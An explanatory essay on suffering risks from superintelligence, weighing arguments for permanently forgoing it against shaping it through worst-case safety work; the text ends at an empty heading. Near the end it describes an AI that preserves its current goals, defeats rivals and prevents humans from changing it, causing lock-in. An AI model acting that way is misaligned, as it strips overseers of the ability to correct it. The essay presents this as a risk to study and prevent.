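# Risks of vast suffering as a reason to forgo superintelligence

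## Suffering risks, superintelligence and what forgoing it means

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of severe suffering on a scale vastly exceeding all suffering on Earth so far. A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all domains. Nobody has built one. A superintelligence could create s-risks by making other technologies possible, such as space settlement and perhaps conscious minds that run on computers. Far more beings could exist than Earth can hold, and some of them might have terrible lives. A few people who give special weight to preventing suffering conclude that humanity should never build superintelligence. Others with similar values would rather influence how it turns out, and many people think that giving it up permanently would mean losing too much.

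The literature on suffering risks is about fifteen years old. The essayist Brian Tomasik wrote the first version of *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* in December 2011, arguing that space colonization would probably add to total suffering even if human values guided it. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, who credit Tomasik with essentially coining the term, distinguished suffering risks from risks of human extinction in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016). Max Daniel introduced the idea to newcomers in a conference talk, *S-risks* (2017), for the Foundational Research Institute, which later renamed itself the Center on Long-Term Risk. Tobias Baumann wrote two short introductions, *S-risk FAQ* (2017) and *A typology of s-risks* (2018). He and Magnus Vinding also founded a second research centre, the Center for Reducing Suffering, according to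 Sentientism's *S-Risks with Tobias Baumann*. The Center on Long-Term Risk now works mainly on worst-case risks from advanced AI, according to its *Research* page, while the Center for Reducing Suffering has the broader mission of reducing severe suffering for all sentient beings.

### Two definitions of suffering risk

Daniel derived his definition from a scheme by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who sorts risks by scope (how many individuals they affect) and severity (how bad they are for each). A fatal car crash is severe but small in scope. Daniel put suffering risks at the far end of both scales. They would be roughly as bad for each victim as life in a factory farm, but would affect so many more victims that the total suffering would far exceed everything Earth has seen.

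This definition is absolute because it compares suffering with a fixed quantity, the suffering in Earth's history. It sets a high threshold. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* reports that farmers worldwide were killing about 70 billion land animals a year for meat by 2020, but Baumann still does not count animal farming as a suffering risk that has come true. He writes that the amount of suffering would have to exceed current suffering by several orders of magnitude.

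Althaus and Gloor instead define suffering risks in relative terms, as risks of events that cause suffering in "cosmically significant amounts", where "significant" means significant relative to expected future suffering. Expected future suffering is the sum, over every way the future might go, of the suffering in that future multiplied by its probability. They include only "action-relevant" suffering in this sum, meaning suffering over which intelligent life from Earth may have some control. This excludes, for example, suffering in a galaxy that no one from Earth can ever reach or influence.

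An event can meet the absolute definition but not the relative one. In a hypothetical case, one unit equals all the suffering in Earth's history, and someone gives a 1% chance to a future with a trillion units and expects almost none otherwise. Their expected future suffering is then ten billion units. A separate event that would add a thousand units meets the absolute definition because it would cause a thousand times as much suffering as all of Earth's history. It doesn't meet the relative definition because it amounts to only one ten-millionth of the suffering this person already expects.

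The relative definition is useful for someone deciding what to work on, because it picks out the events that contribute most to the total. But two people with different forecasts will classify the same event differently. And if humanity stays on Earth and expected suffering is small, a fairly ordinary atrocity could be "significant" relative to it, unless "cosmically" also requires an astronomical scale. The absolute definition is easier to use when deciding whether to build superintelligence, because the parties don't have to agree beforehand on how much suffering the future holds, which is one of the things they disagree about.

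### Good futures that contain vast suffering

Neither definition requires a future to be bad overall. Althaus and Gloor imagine an event that creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future that already contains 10^35 happy ones, so only about one being in ten billion is unhappy. The suffering would still be enormous by earthly standards, since the meat industry, at its 2020 rate, would take about 140 trillion years to slaughter 10^25 animals.

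The total view is the view that the best outcome has the greatest sum of well-being, counting everyone who ever lives. Score each happy life as +1 and each unhappy life as −1, and the sum is

10^35 − 10^25,

which is very nearly 10^35. Someone who holds the total view would prefer that the unhappy beings had never existed, but would still judge this future to be extraordinarily good. To change that verdict one has to count suffering more heavily. Let *w* be the suffering weight, the number of units of happiness that it takes to outweigh one unit of suffering. The sum becomes

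10^35 − *w* × 10^25,

and it stays positive until *w* reaches ten billion.

Daniel also describes a mixed case, a universe that is one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness. If the two are equally dense and equally intense, this future stops being worth having once *w* passes 3. Someone who thinks suffering matters a hundred times as much as happiness should therefore welcome Althaus and Gloor's future and reject Daniel's. A suffering risk has come true in both futures, but how bad each one is overall depends on the proportions of suffering and happiness as well as on the weight, and the term "s-risk" doesn't specify those proportions.

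Mixed futures are also why suffering risks are not simply a kind of existential risk, Bostrom's term for threats to humanity's survival or its long-term potential. Baumann describes all four combinations of the two. An AI that escapes human control could be both an existential risk and a suffering risk. An empty universe would be an existential catastrophe without suffering, and a utopia would involve neither. The fourth case is a thriving civilization that depends on "suffering subroutines", component programs that feel something like pain. If that civilization otherwise achieves everything it hoped for, a suffering risk has come true without an existential catastrophe.

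### Incidental, agential and natural suffering

Writers on the subject usually follow Baumann in sorting suffering risks by their cause.

Incidental suffering is a side effect of pursuing a goal efficiently. Whoever pursues the goal causes a great deal of suffering because they are either indifferent to it or unwilling to use a less efficient method. For example, an advanced AI might run huge numbers of detailed simulations to predict what other agents will do. If the simulated individuals are conscious, they could suffer without anyone having wanted them to. Factory farming is a smaller-scale example.

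Agential suffering is inflicted deliberately. Baumann's simplest example is sadism, where a ruler enjoys inflicting pain and has the technology to do so on a scale that past dictators could not. Hatred of an outgroup or a wish for revenge could have the same result.

Natural suffering happens without any powerful agent causing it, as when wild animals starve or die of disease. It would reach the scale of a suffering risk if animals like Earth's lived on a great many planets. Baumann classifies suffering by its cause rather than by the kind of victim, so if humans carried wildlife to other planets, the resulting suffering would count as incidental.

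Some cases are hard to classify in this scheme. Suppose two AI systems are in conflict, and one threatens to torture beings the other cares about. If it carries out the threat, the torture is intentional, but nobody valued it for its own sake. The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide treats this as agential, whereas Daniel gives conflict its own heading, partly to make the point that people who all dislike suffering can still cause it. He thinks evil intent accounts for only a tiny part of what there is to worry about.

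The scheme also includes risks that don't depend on AI. Humans could spread wildlife to other planets without artificial minds, and any natural suffering on distant planets would continue whether or not humans built a superintelligence. Baumann considers natural suffering the least worrying of the three, since there is no sign so far of life elsewhere. He offers all of his examples as informed guesses and suspects that together they may cover only a small fraction of the ways things could go wrong.

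### The suffering-focused family

Suffering-focused ethics is the family of moral views that give special, though not always exclusive, priority to reducing suffering. These views share many practical conclusions, so their large theoretical differences are easy to overlook.

Negative utilitarianism is the most extreme of these views. In its strict form, the right act is the one that leaves the least total suffering, and happiness has value only where it displaces suffering. On this view, the future Althaus and Gloor describe, with its 10^35 happy beings, is worse than an empty universe because it also contains suffering.

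Lexical views rank outcomes the way a dictionary orders words, comparing suffering first and happiness only to break a tie, so no amount of happiness can outweigh an increase in suffering. Many versions restrict this to extreme suffering. On these versions, a good party may be worth a headache, but no pleasure of that kind is worth torture. The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide classifies negative utilitarianism as a lexical view, and the two agree whenever outcomes differ in how much of the relevant suffering they contain. When suffering is equal, a strict negative utilitarian is indifferent, while someone with a lexical view that also values happiness prefers the happier outcome.

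Weighted views let happiness outweigh suffering but give suffering more weight. They correspond to a finite *w* greater than 1 in the sum above, so a future with happiness *H* and suffering *S* is worth having if *H* is greater than *w* × *S*. Whether a future meets this condition depends on how large *w* is and on what one expects the future to contain. Baumann reports a proposal by Althaus to multiply the weight one gives to suffering by the expected ratio of suffering to happiness. When the product is high, preventing suffering risks looks more urgent than preventing extinction. The product can be high because a person cares a great deal about suffering or because they are pessimistic about the future, so people may support the same policy for different reasons.

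Non-consequentialist views start from what people may do to one another rather than from a ranking of outcomes. Simon Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, draws on the ethics of risk, a branch of philosophy concerned with when it is acceptable to expose others to danger. He describes driving a badly injured stranger to hospital faster than is quite safe for pedestrians. If the danger to them rises only slightly and the drive has a good chance of sparing the stranger chronic pain, he thinks the driver acts rightly. He thinks driving the same way to make someone else's pleasure more intense would be unjustifiable, because that pleasure is a "pure benefit", one that relieves nothing bad. He finds it especially hard to justify exposing people to a risk of great harm without their consent for somebody else's pure benefit. On this approach, one can object to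 gambling with extreme suffering without a figure for *w*.

The procreation asymmetry is the related claim that we have reason not to create miserable lives but no comparable reason to create happy ones. It does not give suffering priority among people who already exist, so someone can accept it and reject the other views in this family.

### Pausing, banning and forgoing

Proposals to stop building superintelligence differ mainly in how long they are meant to last. A pause is a halt to frontier AI development that is meant to end, for instance when researchers know how to make the systems safe. A ban is an enforced legal prohibition on building superintelligence, with no fixed end. Legislators can repeal a ban, and some people may support one in the hope that a wiser generation will lift it. Forgoing superintelligence means never building it, whether by law, agreement or abstention.

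A ban is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for forgoing superintelligence. A ban that collapses after forty years is in effect a long pause. Humanity could forgo superintelligence without a ban if everyone able to build it chose not to, though that would take unusual restraint from every later generation.

A permanent halt also requires a different policy from a temporary slowdown. A government that wants to slow AI for ten years can limit the computing power that companies use to train their systems, and it may gain some time even if other countries don't follow. A permanent halt has to keep working after people invent methods that don't need large computers. It has to bind private groups as well as states, including in countries and under governments that don't exist yet.

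Forgoing superintelligence also conflicts with the standard account of existential risk because it is permanent. In 2002, Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) similarly defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Both definitions would cover a civilization that survived in comfort for a million years but had permanently shut itself off from most of what it could have become. If much of what humanity could become is out of reach without superintelligence, then forgoing it counts as lost potential. A pause, even one of several decades, does not, because the potential is still there when it ends.

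That premise can be challenged. Given enough centuries, human researchers with narrower AI tools might achieve many of the same things, in which case forgoing superintelligence would cause a delay and perhaps little other loss. The word "potential" can be contested too. Baumann points out that its meaning depends on one's values. If the potential worth protecting is that of a future without severe suffering, then every suffering risk is an existential risk by definition, including those in which civilization flourishes. Knutsson goes further and denies that failing to create good things is a disaster. If a lifeless planet stays lifeless, for example, he sees nothing bad about that and nothing that anyone needs to put right.

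## The case for forgoing superintelligence to avoid vast suffering

Few people have argued at length that humanity should never build superintelligence because of the suffering it could bring. The fullest academic defence of a similar view is *AAAI*, in which the philosopher Sander Beckers argues for a ban on conscious AI, not on superintelligence as such. The argument below is therefore reconstructed from claims that different authors make separately.

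1. If humanity builds superintelligence, there is a real chance of vast suffering.
2. If humanity never builds it, the expected amount of vast suffering is much smaller.
3. The goods that humanity would give up do not outweigh that difference.
4. Nobody can reverse the decision to build.
5. Humanity is able to refrain permanently.

Therefore, humanity should forgo superintelligence.

### What follows if a premise is false

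In support of premise 1, Sotala and Gloor (2017) argue in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* that suffering risks are comparable to human extinction in severity and probability. Althaus and Gloor, in a paper for the Center on Long-Term Risk, point out that the premise comes true if any one of many scenarios happens. Suppose vast suffering could come about in ten ways, each with a probability of 1%. If they are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%. If a single mistake would cause all ten, the chance is only 1%.

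Some of these scenarios involve an AI that does what people want. In *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, jonleighton and david-veldran (2026) warn that aligning powerful AI with society's present values could amplify society's moral blind spots and even lock them in for a very long time. Someone who thinks the combined probability of all scenarios of vast suffering is negligible has no suffering-based reason to forgo superintelligence, but may still oppose it for fear of extinction.

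Premise 2 is a comparison, so evidence that superintelligence is dangerous doesn't establish it. Sotala and Gloor think superintelligence could prevent suffering risks as well as cause them. If humans would spread through space anyway, a well-designed superintelligence might stop them from taking factory farms or wild animals along. Even if premise 1 is true, vast suffering gives no reason to choose either path if the risk is just as high without superintelligence. If the risk is higher without it, people who want to prevent suffering should want somebody to build it, as safely as possible.

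People who accept both forecasts can still disagree about premise 3. Daniel says that preventing the suffering in his mixed universe seems valuable on all plausible moral views, but that how important it is may depend on the view. Someone who thinks the happiness in such a universe outweighs the suffering should build superintelligence while trying to reduce the suffering.

Without premise 4, the argument would support a cautious trial, in which people built a superintelligence, watched what it did and shut it down at the first sign of trouble. But even if premise 4 is true, and building is irreversible while waiting is not, that is only a reason to wait, and a long pause would satisfy it. To argue that people should never build a superintelligence, a defender also has to claim that premises 1 to 3 will stay true however much people learn. Beckers doesn't claim this, and says in a footnote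 that his conclusion would no longer stand if someone discovered a way to develop conscious AI that was certain to avoid extreme suffering. A defender of permanent forgoing might answer that no test could show how a superintelligence will behave over millions of years, or that each time a generation reopens the question, it risks answering wrongly.

If premise 5 is false, a world without superintelligence may still be better. But someone trying to reduce suffering then has to choose among futures in which somebody builds it, and influencing how they build it looks like the better use of effort. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes developers who worry about catastrophe as caught in a collective action problem, where each has reason to keep going as long as the others do. A binding agreement could change those incentives.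 However, the proposal is aimed at premature creation, and its case rests on the risk of catastrophe in general. Forgoing superintelligence permanently would require an agreement that held even after many people had come to think the technology was safe.

### The argument as an inequality

Premises 1 to 3 can be combined in one formula. Let *H₁* be the expected goods in a future with superintelligence and *H₀* the expected goods in a future without it. Each future also has a chance of vast suffering, which counts against it. The two futures are worth

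*H₁* − *k* × *pS* with superintelligence, and

*H₀* − *k* × *p₀S₀* without it.

Forgoing is better if the second figure is higher. Writing *G* for *H₁* − *H₀* and rearranging gives the condition

*k*(*pS* − *p₀S₀*) > *G*.

Here *k* is the suffering weight, written as *w* in the earlier sums. The probability of vast suffering if humanity builds superintelligence is *p*, and *S* is the size of that suffering, which depends on how many beings suffer, how badly and for how long. The symbols *p₀* and *S₀* are the same quantities for a future without superintelligence. Since vast suffering could take many forms, *pS* is shorthand for multiplying each scenario's probability by the size of its suffering and adding the results.

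*G* is the expected good that humanity gives up. It already allows for the possibility that superintelligence brings no benefits. For example, if there is a 50% chance that it kills everyone, *G* includes only half of its promised benefits, minus half the value of the lives people would otherwise have led.

Althaus and Gloor make a similar comparison. They liken efforts to prevent extinction to buying tickets in a lottery over possible futures, some wonderful and some terrible. The tickets are worth buying only if the expected ratio of happiness to suffering is higher than one's "normative exchange rate", their term for the suffering weight. If *p₀S₀* is zero, the inequality reduces to the same test, because forgoing is then better whenever *k* is higher than *G* divided by *pS*. Althaus and Gloor want people with suffering-focused values to reduce the number of terrible tickets and to cooperate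 with people who want humanity to have a long future in space. They don't conclude that anyone should refuse the lottery.

A high suffering weight doesn't always favour forgoing. Superintelligence might relieve ordinary suffering, such as that of disease, which is too small in scale to count towards *S* or *S₀*. Let *R* be the expected amount it would relieve. Anyone who gives suffering extra weight has to give it here too, so *G* becomes *B* + *kR*, where *B* stands for the remaining goods, such as extra happiness. The condition for forgoing is then

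*k*(*pS* − *p₀S₀* − *R*) > *B*.

If the bracket is positive, a large enough *k* makes forgoing superintelligence the better choice. If it is zero or negative, no value of *k* does, unless *B* is negative because superintelligence would probably kill everyone. A strict negative utilitarian ignores *B* and looks only at whether the bracket is positive. For that person, premise 3 is not really a separate question, and the choice depends almost entirely on forecasts of how much suffering each future contains, which later sections assess.

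### Imposing a risk on those who cannot consent

Knutsson's work on the ethics of risk suggests a way to reach the same conclusion without first adding up happiness and suffering. He thinks there is something wrong with exposing other people to serious danger even if nothing happens to them, as when a drunk driver gets home without hitting anyone. In his view, whoever creates the danger has to justify it to each person exposed, and when the danger is extreme suffering, larger potential gains for other people aren't enough to justify it.

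He also thinks it matters who takes the risk and who benefits. An old hermit with no family who swims alone in the wilderness may drown, but he has chosen the risk and gets the enjoyment. Risking someone else's life to make a fortune for oneself is much worse. He suggests that being created with a happy life might be a pure benefit, meaning one that doesn't relieve anything bad, if one sets aside its effects on others.

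Knutsson applies these ideas to projects that would settle space and greatly increase the number of beings. The future beings at risk can't consent. The possible harm is extreme, and the intended benefit is happiness for beings who would otherwise never exist. The beings at risk are probably not the ones who would benefit, because a very good future and a very bad one would contain different individuals.

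The beings who would suffer if superintelligence went badly would mostly not be the ones who would benefit if it went well. Who comes into existence depends on who meets whom and when they have children, and, for minds that run on computers, on which programs people choose to run. After a few generations, two very different futures would have few individuals in common, if any. A patient who agrees to a dangerous operation accepts a chance of harm in return for a chance of recovery, but a being tormented in the bad future never had a chance of living in the good one. The main exception is people alive when the decision is made, who might live to see either outcome.

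Knutsson does not propose banning AI or forgoing superintelligence. The AI measures he mentions are safety mechanisms and avoiding arms races, and the two interventions he discusses at length are moral improvement and preventing the most dangerous conflicts. To extend his argument to superintelligence, one must also claim that building it would expose future beings to extreme suffering they would not otherwise face, and that its benefits to others would be pure benefits.

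The claim about pure benefits is only partly true. If superintelligence cured cancer or chronic pain, it would relieve something very bad, which makes building it more like rushing the injured stranger to hospital. But Knutsson approves of that drive provided it adds little danger and has a good chance of helping. Superintelligence could cause harm far worse than the diseases it cured, and to far more beings. They still couldn't consent, and most of them would not be the patients who recovered. Knutsson also points out that many ways to prevent or relieve illness create little risk. If ordinary research would eventually find the same cures, the added benefit of superintelligence is the suffering it relieves in the meantime, which may still be a great deal.

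Applied this way, his argument gives a strong reason not to build superintelligence merely to fill the universe with happy beings. It gives a weaker reason not to build it to cure disease, because then one has to ask how much risk the relief would justify. Answering that requires estimates of the same quantities as the inequality, so the argument still needs some of the forecasts.

A defender could reply that people who decline to build superintelligence don't impose anything on the patients it would have cured. Knutsson raises a similar possibility about having children. He finds it a stretch to say that an adult who decides not to have a child has exposed others to the risks that child would have reduced. He says this might matter morally but doesn't rely on it. This reply fits abstention better than a ban, since enforcing a ban means stopping other people from building something that might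 save lives.

### Who has argued for it

The people who come closest to this position mostly do not ask for a permanent halt to superintelligence. Beckers assumes that an AI could be superintelligent and that an AI could suffer, though he considers both assumptions highly controversial. If machines can have some human mental properties to a degree far beyond the human range, he sees no reason why intelligence should be the only one. An AI might then be capable of "supersuffering", suffering far beyond anything a human could experience.

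Copying would make this worse. Two identical minds may be no more intelligent than one, except in speed, but torturing both would cause twice as much suffering. A fast computer could also fit years of experience into a few seconds, and a software bug could cause suffering in billions of AIs before anyone noticed. Beckers therefore thinks laws against mistreating AIs wouldn't be enough.

He considers three reasons for going ahead anyway. One is that everything humanity does carries some risk of terrible suffering. He replies that people can be certain of avoiding AI suffering by never trying to create such an AI, whereas no acceptable policy guarantees that humans will never suffer terribly. Even curing cancer might save a future dictator's life. This shows a difference between the two cases, but it doesn't show that the risk isn't worth taking. A patient can be certain of avoiding the dangers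 of an operation by refusing it, and may still be right to have it.

Another objection is that AIs might experience enormous pleasure instead. Beckers replies that it would clearly be immoral to press a button that has a 50% chance of breaking a random person's leg and a 50% chance of healing someone's broken leg. In the inequality, a harm and a benefit of equal size and probability cancel out when *k* is 1, and the button is bad for any higher *k*. Beckers admits that a strict utilitarian who weighs pleasure and suffering equally could disagree if extreme pleasure were significantly more likely than extreme suffering.

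The last reason is that AI would benefit humanity. Beckers replies that people may be able to flourish just as well without it, and that if AI suffering counts as much as human suffering, any near-term benefits would be tiny compared with astronomical suffering.

He concludes that humanity should not try to create a conscious AI. This would rule out a conscious AI of modest intelligence but allow a superintelligence that felt nothing, even though such a system could create other beings that suffered. His argument therefore supports forgoing superintelligence only if a superintelligence would be conscious or likely to create conscious minds.

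Beckers builds on the work of Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher of mind, who wrote in 2013 that people should not even risk creating artificial suffering unless they had good reasons. Metzinger also co-wrote a 2015 policy paper with Althaus, Gloor and others. Beckers quotes its advice to avoid or delay creating sentient artificial life wherever possible, because people could copy it so quickly.

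The case also has some support among people who campaign on AI. In 2025 a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum backed a moratorium much more to reduce intense suffering than to prevent human extinction. The commenter thought campaigners should still talk about extinction in public, because that message seemed clearer and less likely to backfire. If others reason the same way, more supporters of a moratorium may be concerned about suffering than say so publicly. However, the commenter was supporting the campaign group PauseAI, which wants a ban on more powerful general AI only until people know how to build it safely.

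A post on the forum LessWrong, *ai doomers should raise hell*, recommends the opposite strategy. It urges campaigners to emphasize suffering, arguing that the idea of machines inflicting it grips people in a way that extinction does not. It proposes a permanent ban on building AI that can cause sustained human suffering, alongside the bans on torture and biological weapons. Almost any superintelligence would presumably violate it. But the ban doesn't cover the suffering of animals and digital minds, which is central to many of the scenarios in premise 1.

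The better-known calls for a halt are about extinction. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants an enforced global moratorium on superintelligence "for as long as necessary", because it thinks the most likely result of building one with anything like current methods is that everyone dies. People worried about suffering could support the same moratorium, but the two groups might disagree about when to lift it. If researchers found a way to build a superintelligence that reliably obeyed humans, MIRI's main objection would be much weaker, but people worried about suffering would still have to ask what the humans in charge would do with it. Not everyone with that worry favours a halt. Vinding, in *Thoughts on AI pause*, doesn't oppose campaigning for one but doubts that it is among the best ways to reduce future suffering.

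### Why forgoing superintelligence is not the same as welcoming extinction

People can forgo superintelligence without seeking human extinction, which suffering-focused views have a reputation for implying would be good. Those alive today would go on living, and could have children and continue to improve medicine. If MIRI is right about the danger of superintelligence, forgoing it would also make human extinction less likely.

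The suspicion arises because some of the same reasoning applies to both. In March 2025, users of the Effective Altruism Forum debated whether it was better to prevent extinction or to improve the futures in which people survive (Tremlett, 2025, *Discussion Thread*). One participant, John Salter, wrote that the far future looked bad on balance, so reducing the risk of extinction only made things worse. Greg Colbourn asked why he didn't work to increase that risk instead. Salter answered that it would be hard to do without breaking good rules, such as those against lying and killing. A defender of forgoing superintelligence doesn't need this answer, because nobody has to die for it to remain unbuilt.

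Whether a person prefers forgoing superintelligence to extinction depends on what they value besides preventing suffering. A strict negative utilitarian has reason to prefer a painless extinction, which would prevent all future human suffering, whereas forgoing superintelligence would leave disease and grief in place. Other suffering-focused views give weight to more than suffering. Knutsson thinks people should treat an involuntary extinction much like any other event that kills huge numbers of people, so ten billion deaths are far worse than ten million. But he denies that the absence of happy future generations would be an additional disaster. Beckers rules out any policy that is certain to cause human extinction, taking it for granted that such a policy is unacceptable.

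The argument from consent is harder to keep separate from an argument against having children. Parents can't ask their children for permission before having them, and every child faces some risk of a terrible life. Knutsson himself notes that by continuing to exist and have children, people make the suffering of later generations possible. If exposing future beings to a risk of extreme suffering without their consent were always wrong, having children would be wrong too. Beckers answers that most people have lives worth living, and that even if a child and an AI had the same probability of extreme suffering, the amount at stake for the AI would be astronomically greater. This answer lets Beckers object to superintelligence without objecting to having children, but it relies on the size of the possible harm as well as on consent.

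## The case for shaping superintelligence instead of banning it

Most people who specialize in suffering risks try to shape advanced AI rather than campaign to ban it. They doubt a ban would succeed, and they see others already campaigning for one while hardly anyone works on preventing the worst outcomes. Seeking a permanent ban would also set them against people who want a flourishing future, and a failed ban might make the world more dangerous.

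Doubts about whether a ban could succeed, or whether one more campaigner would help, bear on how a few people should spend their time, but they don't show that a ban would be bad. Someone can think humanity should forgo superintelligence and still spend a career making it less dangerous, just as a doctor who wants the government to ban cigarettes may do more good by treating lung disease.

### What one more campaigner can achieve

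Vinding argues that even if a pause would be good and campaigners could win one, they might do more good by working on something else. His two alternatives are worst-case AI safety, which is research on making the worst outcomes of AI less likely, and persuading more people to prioritize suffering risks.

A small extension of the earlier inequality shows what this comparison depends on. Let *q* be the probability that somebody builds superintelligence. The expected amount of vast suffering is then

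*q* × *pS* + (1 − *q*) × *p₀S₀*,

where *pS* is the expected amount with superintelligence and *p₀S₀* the expected amount without it. A campaign that lowers *q* by an amount *d* removes *d* × (*pS* − *p₀S₀*). Research that cuts *pS* by a fraction *f* removes *q* × *f* × *pS*. Suppose *q* is 90%, and a world without superintelligence has half as much expected vast suffering as a world with it. A campaign that lowers *q* by one percentage point then removes 0.005 × *pS*, and research does equally well if it cuts *pS* by about 0.56%.

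The numbers are invented, but the formula shows which beliefs matter. A high *q* makes research more valuable, because people are more likely to need the results. The worse we expect the world to be without superintelligence, the less valuable a ban is, because it would prevent less suffering. If nobody can influence what a superintelligence will do, *f* is zero and campaigning for a ban is the better choice even if it is unlikely to succeed, provided that superintelligence would add to vast suffering at all.

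There are good reasons to think *q* is high. Supporters of a halt accept that it would have to cover research as well as large computers. *Why a research ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that a single paper in 2017 started the boom in large language models. The paper described an algorithm that made it practical to train them on specialized commercial hardware. Further breakthroughs might make training possible on ordinary consumer machines. Governments would then need much more intrusive measures to prevent superintelligence, and those measures would fail sooner.

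Supporters of a ban can answer that humanity has held back from other technologies, such as human cloning and advanced biological weapons. These precedents are somewhat encouraging, but cloning a person brings little commercial or military advantage, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a large biological weapons programme after signing the treaty banning such weapons.

A ban may also do no good unless it succeeds almost completely. The researcher Michael St Jules made a similar point about extinction in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), a written debate on the Effective Altruism Forum. He wrote that humanity either dies out or doesn't, whereas the values of future agents can vary by degrees, so one person may have a better chance of shifting those values slightly than of being the reason humanity survives. Similarly, an agreement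 that stops nine developers out of ten may barely reduce the danger, while a partial improvement in how developers train their systems could still prevent some suffering. But an incomplete ban may still be useful if it delays superintelligence.

The political climate has become friendlier to limits on AI, though not much friendlier to permanent ones. Polls find that a strong majority opposes building machines smarter than humans. In October 2025 the Statement on Superintelligence, organized by the Future of Life Institute, called for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that development can proceed safely and the public strongly supports it. The 2026 calls to pace AI development are more modest, because a developer who slows down still intends to build superintelligence. No major government has prohibited it. A pause therefore looks more achievable than it did when Vinding wrote in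 2024, but premise 5 of the argument for forgoing superintelligence, that humanity is able to refrain permanently, has gained little support. Even the Statement would allow its prohibition to end, and neither of its conditions for that mentions suffering. People who worry about suffering could usefully press for a third condition that does.

The other argument against joining the campaign is that suffering risks are more neglected than extinction risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues in its guide that the best opportunities are more likely to remain when few people work on a problem, and that far less effort goes into suffering risks than into preventing human extinction. At the symposium, the philosopher Will MacAskill illustrated the potential support for preventing extinction. The US government values an American life at about $10 million when it decides how much to spend on safety.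 At that rate, a reduction of 0.1 percentage points in the risk of a catastrophe that would kill every American is worth more than $1 trillion. By contrast, he thought there was hardly any interest in making sure that an AI that kills everyone at least leaves a somewhat better future behind.

Other participants doubted the calculation. Toby Tremlett, who hosted the symposium, said that officials use the $10 million figure to choose between much smaller investments, and that it makes little sense for extinction. MacAskill himself didn't expect anyone to spend such sums. The contrast doesn't depend on the figure, though, because almost anyone can see why they should care about being killed, and the people who would suffer in a distant future have no vote.

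Even so, neglected work isn't always the better choice. The guide concedes that people with other motives may already be doing much of what would help, such as trying to reduce political polarization. Mass campaigns can also become more effective as they grow, so the ten-thousandth supporter of a moratorium might add more than the tenth.

### Preventing the worst without getting everything right

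Gloor set out an early version of worst-case safety in a 2016 essay that recommended "fail-safe" measures. Most work on AI alignment aims to give an AI the right goals. Fail-safe measures are meant to prevent vast suffering if that attempt fails, much as a lift's emergency brake is meant to protect the passengers if the cable breaks.

This approach distinguishes between outcomes that most discussions of AI risk treat alike. Sotala and Gloor write that most of the attention has gone to literal extinction and to "value extinction", in which some form of humanity may survive but an AI controls the future according to values that everyone alive today would consider worthless. An AI could bring about value extinction by covering the galaxy with empty factories or with tormented minds. For someone trying to reduce suffering, getting the empty factories instead of the tormented minds would be an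 enormous success.

Gloor argued that avoiding very bad outcomes might be much easier than getting everything right. One reason, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's guide, is that a utopia needs many things to go well together, whereas vast suffering may depend on a relatively simple condition that people could remove. If a good future requires ten independent successes, each with a 90% chance, the chance of achieving it is about 35%. But vast suffering could come about in many ways, and preventing all of them also requires many successes. The argument is strongest for someone who would be satisfied with removing one or two of the most likely causes.

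The guide also argues that aligning AI with human intentions is neither sufficient nor necessary for preventing suffering risks. The people an aligned AI obeys may be cruel or indifferent, and an AI that escapes human control could pursue goals that involve no suffering. Someone whose only goal is to reduce suffering therefore has reason to look for improvements that ordinary alignment research would miss.

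In 2018 Gloor wrote a longer essay on priorities for "downside-focused" views, which mainly aim to reduce bad things such as suffering. The guide traces the usual argument for working on suffering risks to that essay and to a later one by Baumann. The argument has three premises: people should try to influence the long-term future, reducing intense suffering should be among their top aims, and the best way to do so is to prevent the worst plausible outcomes. These premises don't rule out a ban, and they would support one if forgoing superintelligence were the most reliable way to prevent the worst outcomes. The preference for shaping depends on the further judgement that a ban is unlikely, or unlikely to help.

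Baumann has worked on both of Vinding's alternatives. He wrote an introduction to worst-case AI safety in 2018, and his book *Avoiding the Worst* (2022) also recommends broader measures such as moral advocacy and better politics. Broad measures suit someone who doubts that anyone can foresee exactly how vast suffering would arise. Examples include a norm against risking large-scale suffering, and political institutions that make compromise easier. Targeted measures, such as designing AI systems that are less prone to destructive conflict, depend more on foreseeing the right scenario. But they change fewer other things, so they have fewer ways to go wrong.

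The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes some of this work. In 2025 the centre's researchers studied how language models come to adopt malicious personas, and worked on "safe Pareto improvements", changes to how AI systems bargain that would leave no party worse off. For 2026 the centre planned to turn its bargaining work into specific requests to AI companies. It was trying to raise $400,000 to meet its target budget, and both its executive director and research director had left during the previous year. The field is small enough that a few more people could make a noticeable difference.

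A 2026 proposal for "suffering-focused AI governance" would apply the same priority to public policy. It involves identifying which uses of AI will affect suffering most, and which of the resulting problems are solvable and neglected. Many of the policies it considers are familiar, such as better monitoring of AI systems, restrictions on their use and international cooperation. Its distinctive step is to check whether policies designed for other purposes, such as national security, also reduce suffering, and to work out how to change those that don't. Policymakers could assess a moratorium in the same way, so they wouldn't have to choose between shaping AI and restricting it. *AI things that are perhaps as important as human-controlled AI* similarly lists a wide range of issues that people may have to settle before or while they build advanced AI.

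All this work depends on the assumption that its effects will last. At the symposium, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen worried that the effects of attempts to improve values and institutions would fade over time, whereas extinction is permanent. He made an exception for lock-in, a state in which values or institutions become fixed for a very long time. MacAskill replied that lock-in this century was quite a bit more likely than extinction. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction was at least as likely.

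The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide explains how an AI could cause lock-in. An AI that evaluates plans by its present goals will tend to preserve those goals, because a successor with different goals would serve the present ones badly. If the first AI able to defeat its rivals also prevents humans from changing it, the goals it has at that moment could last indefinitely. On this account, shaping can do the most good before anyone builds such a system and may do very little afterwards.

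### Whether human control would mean less suffering

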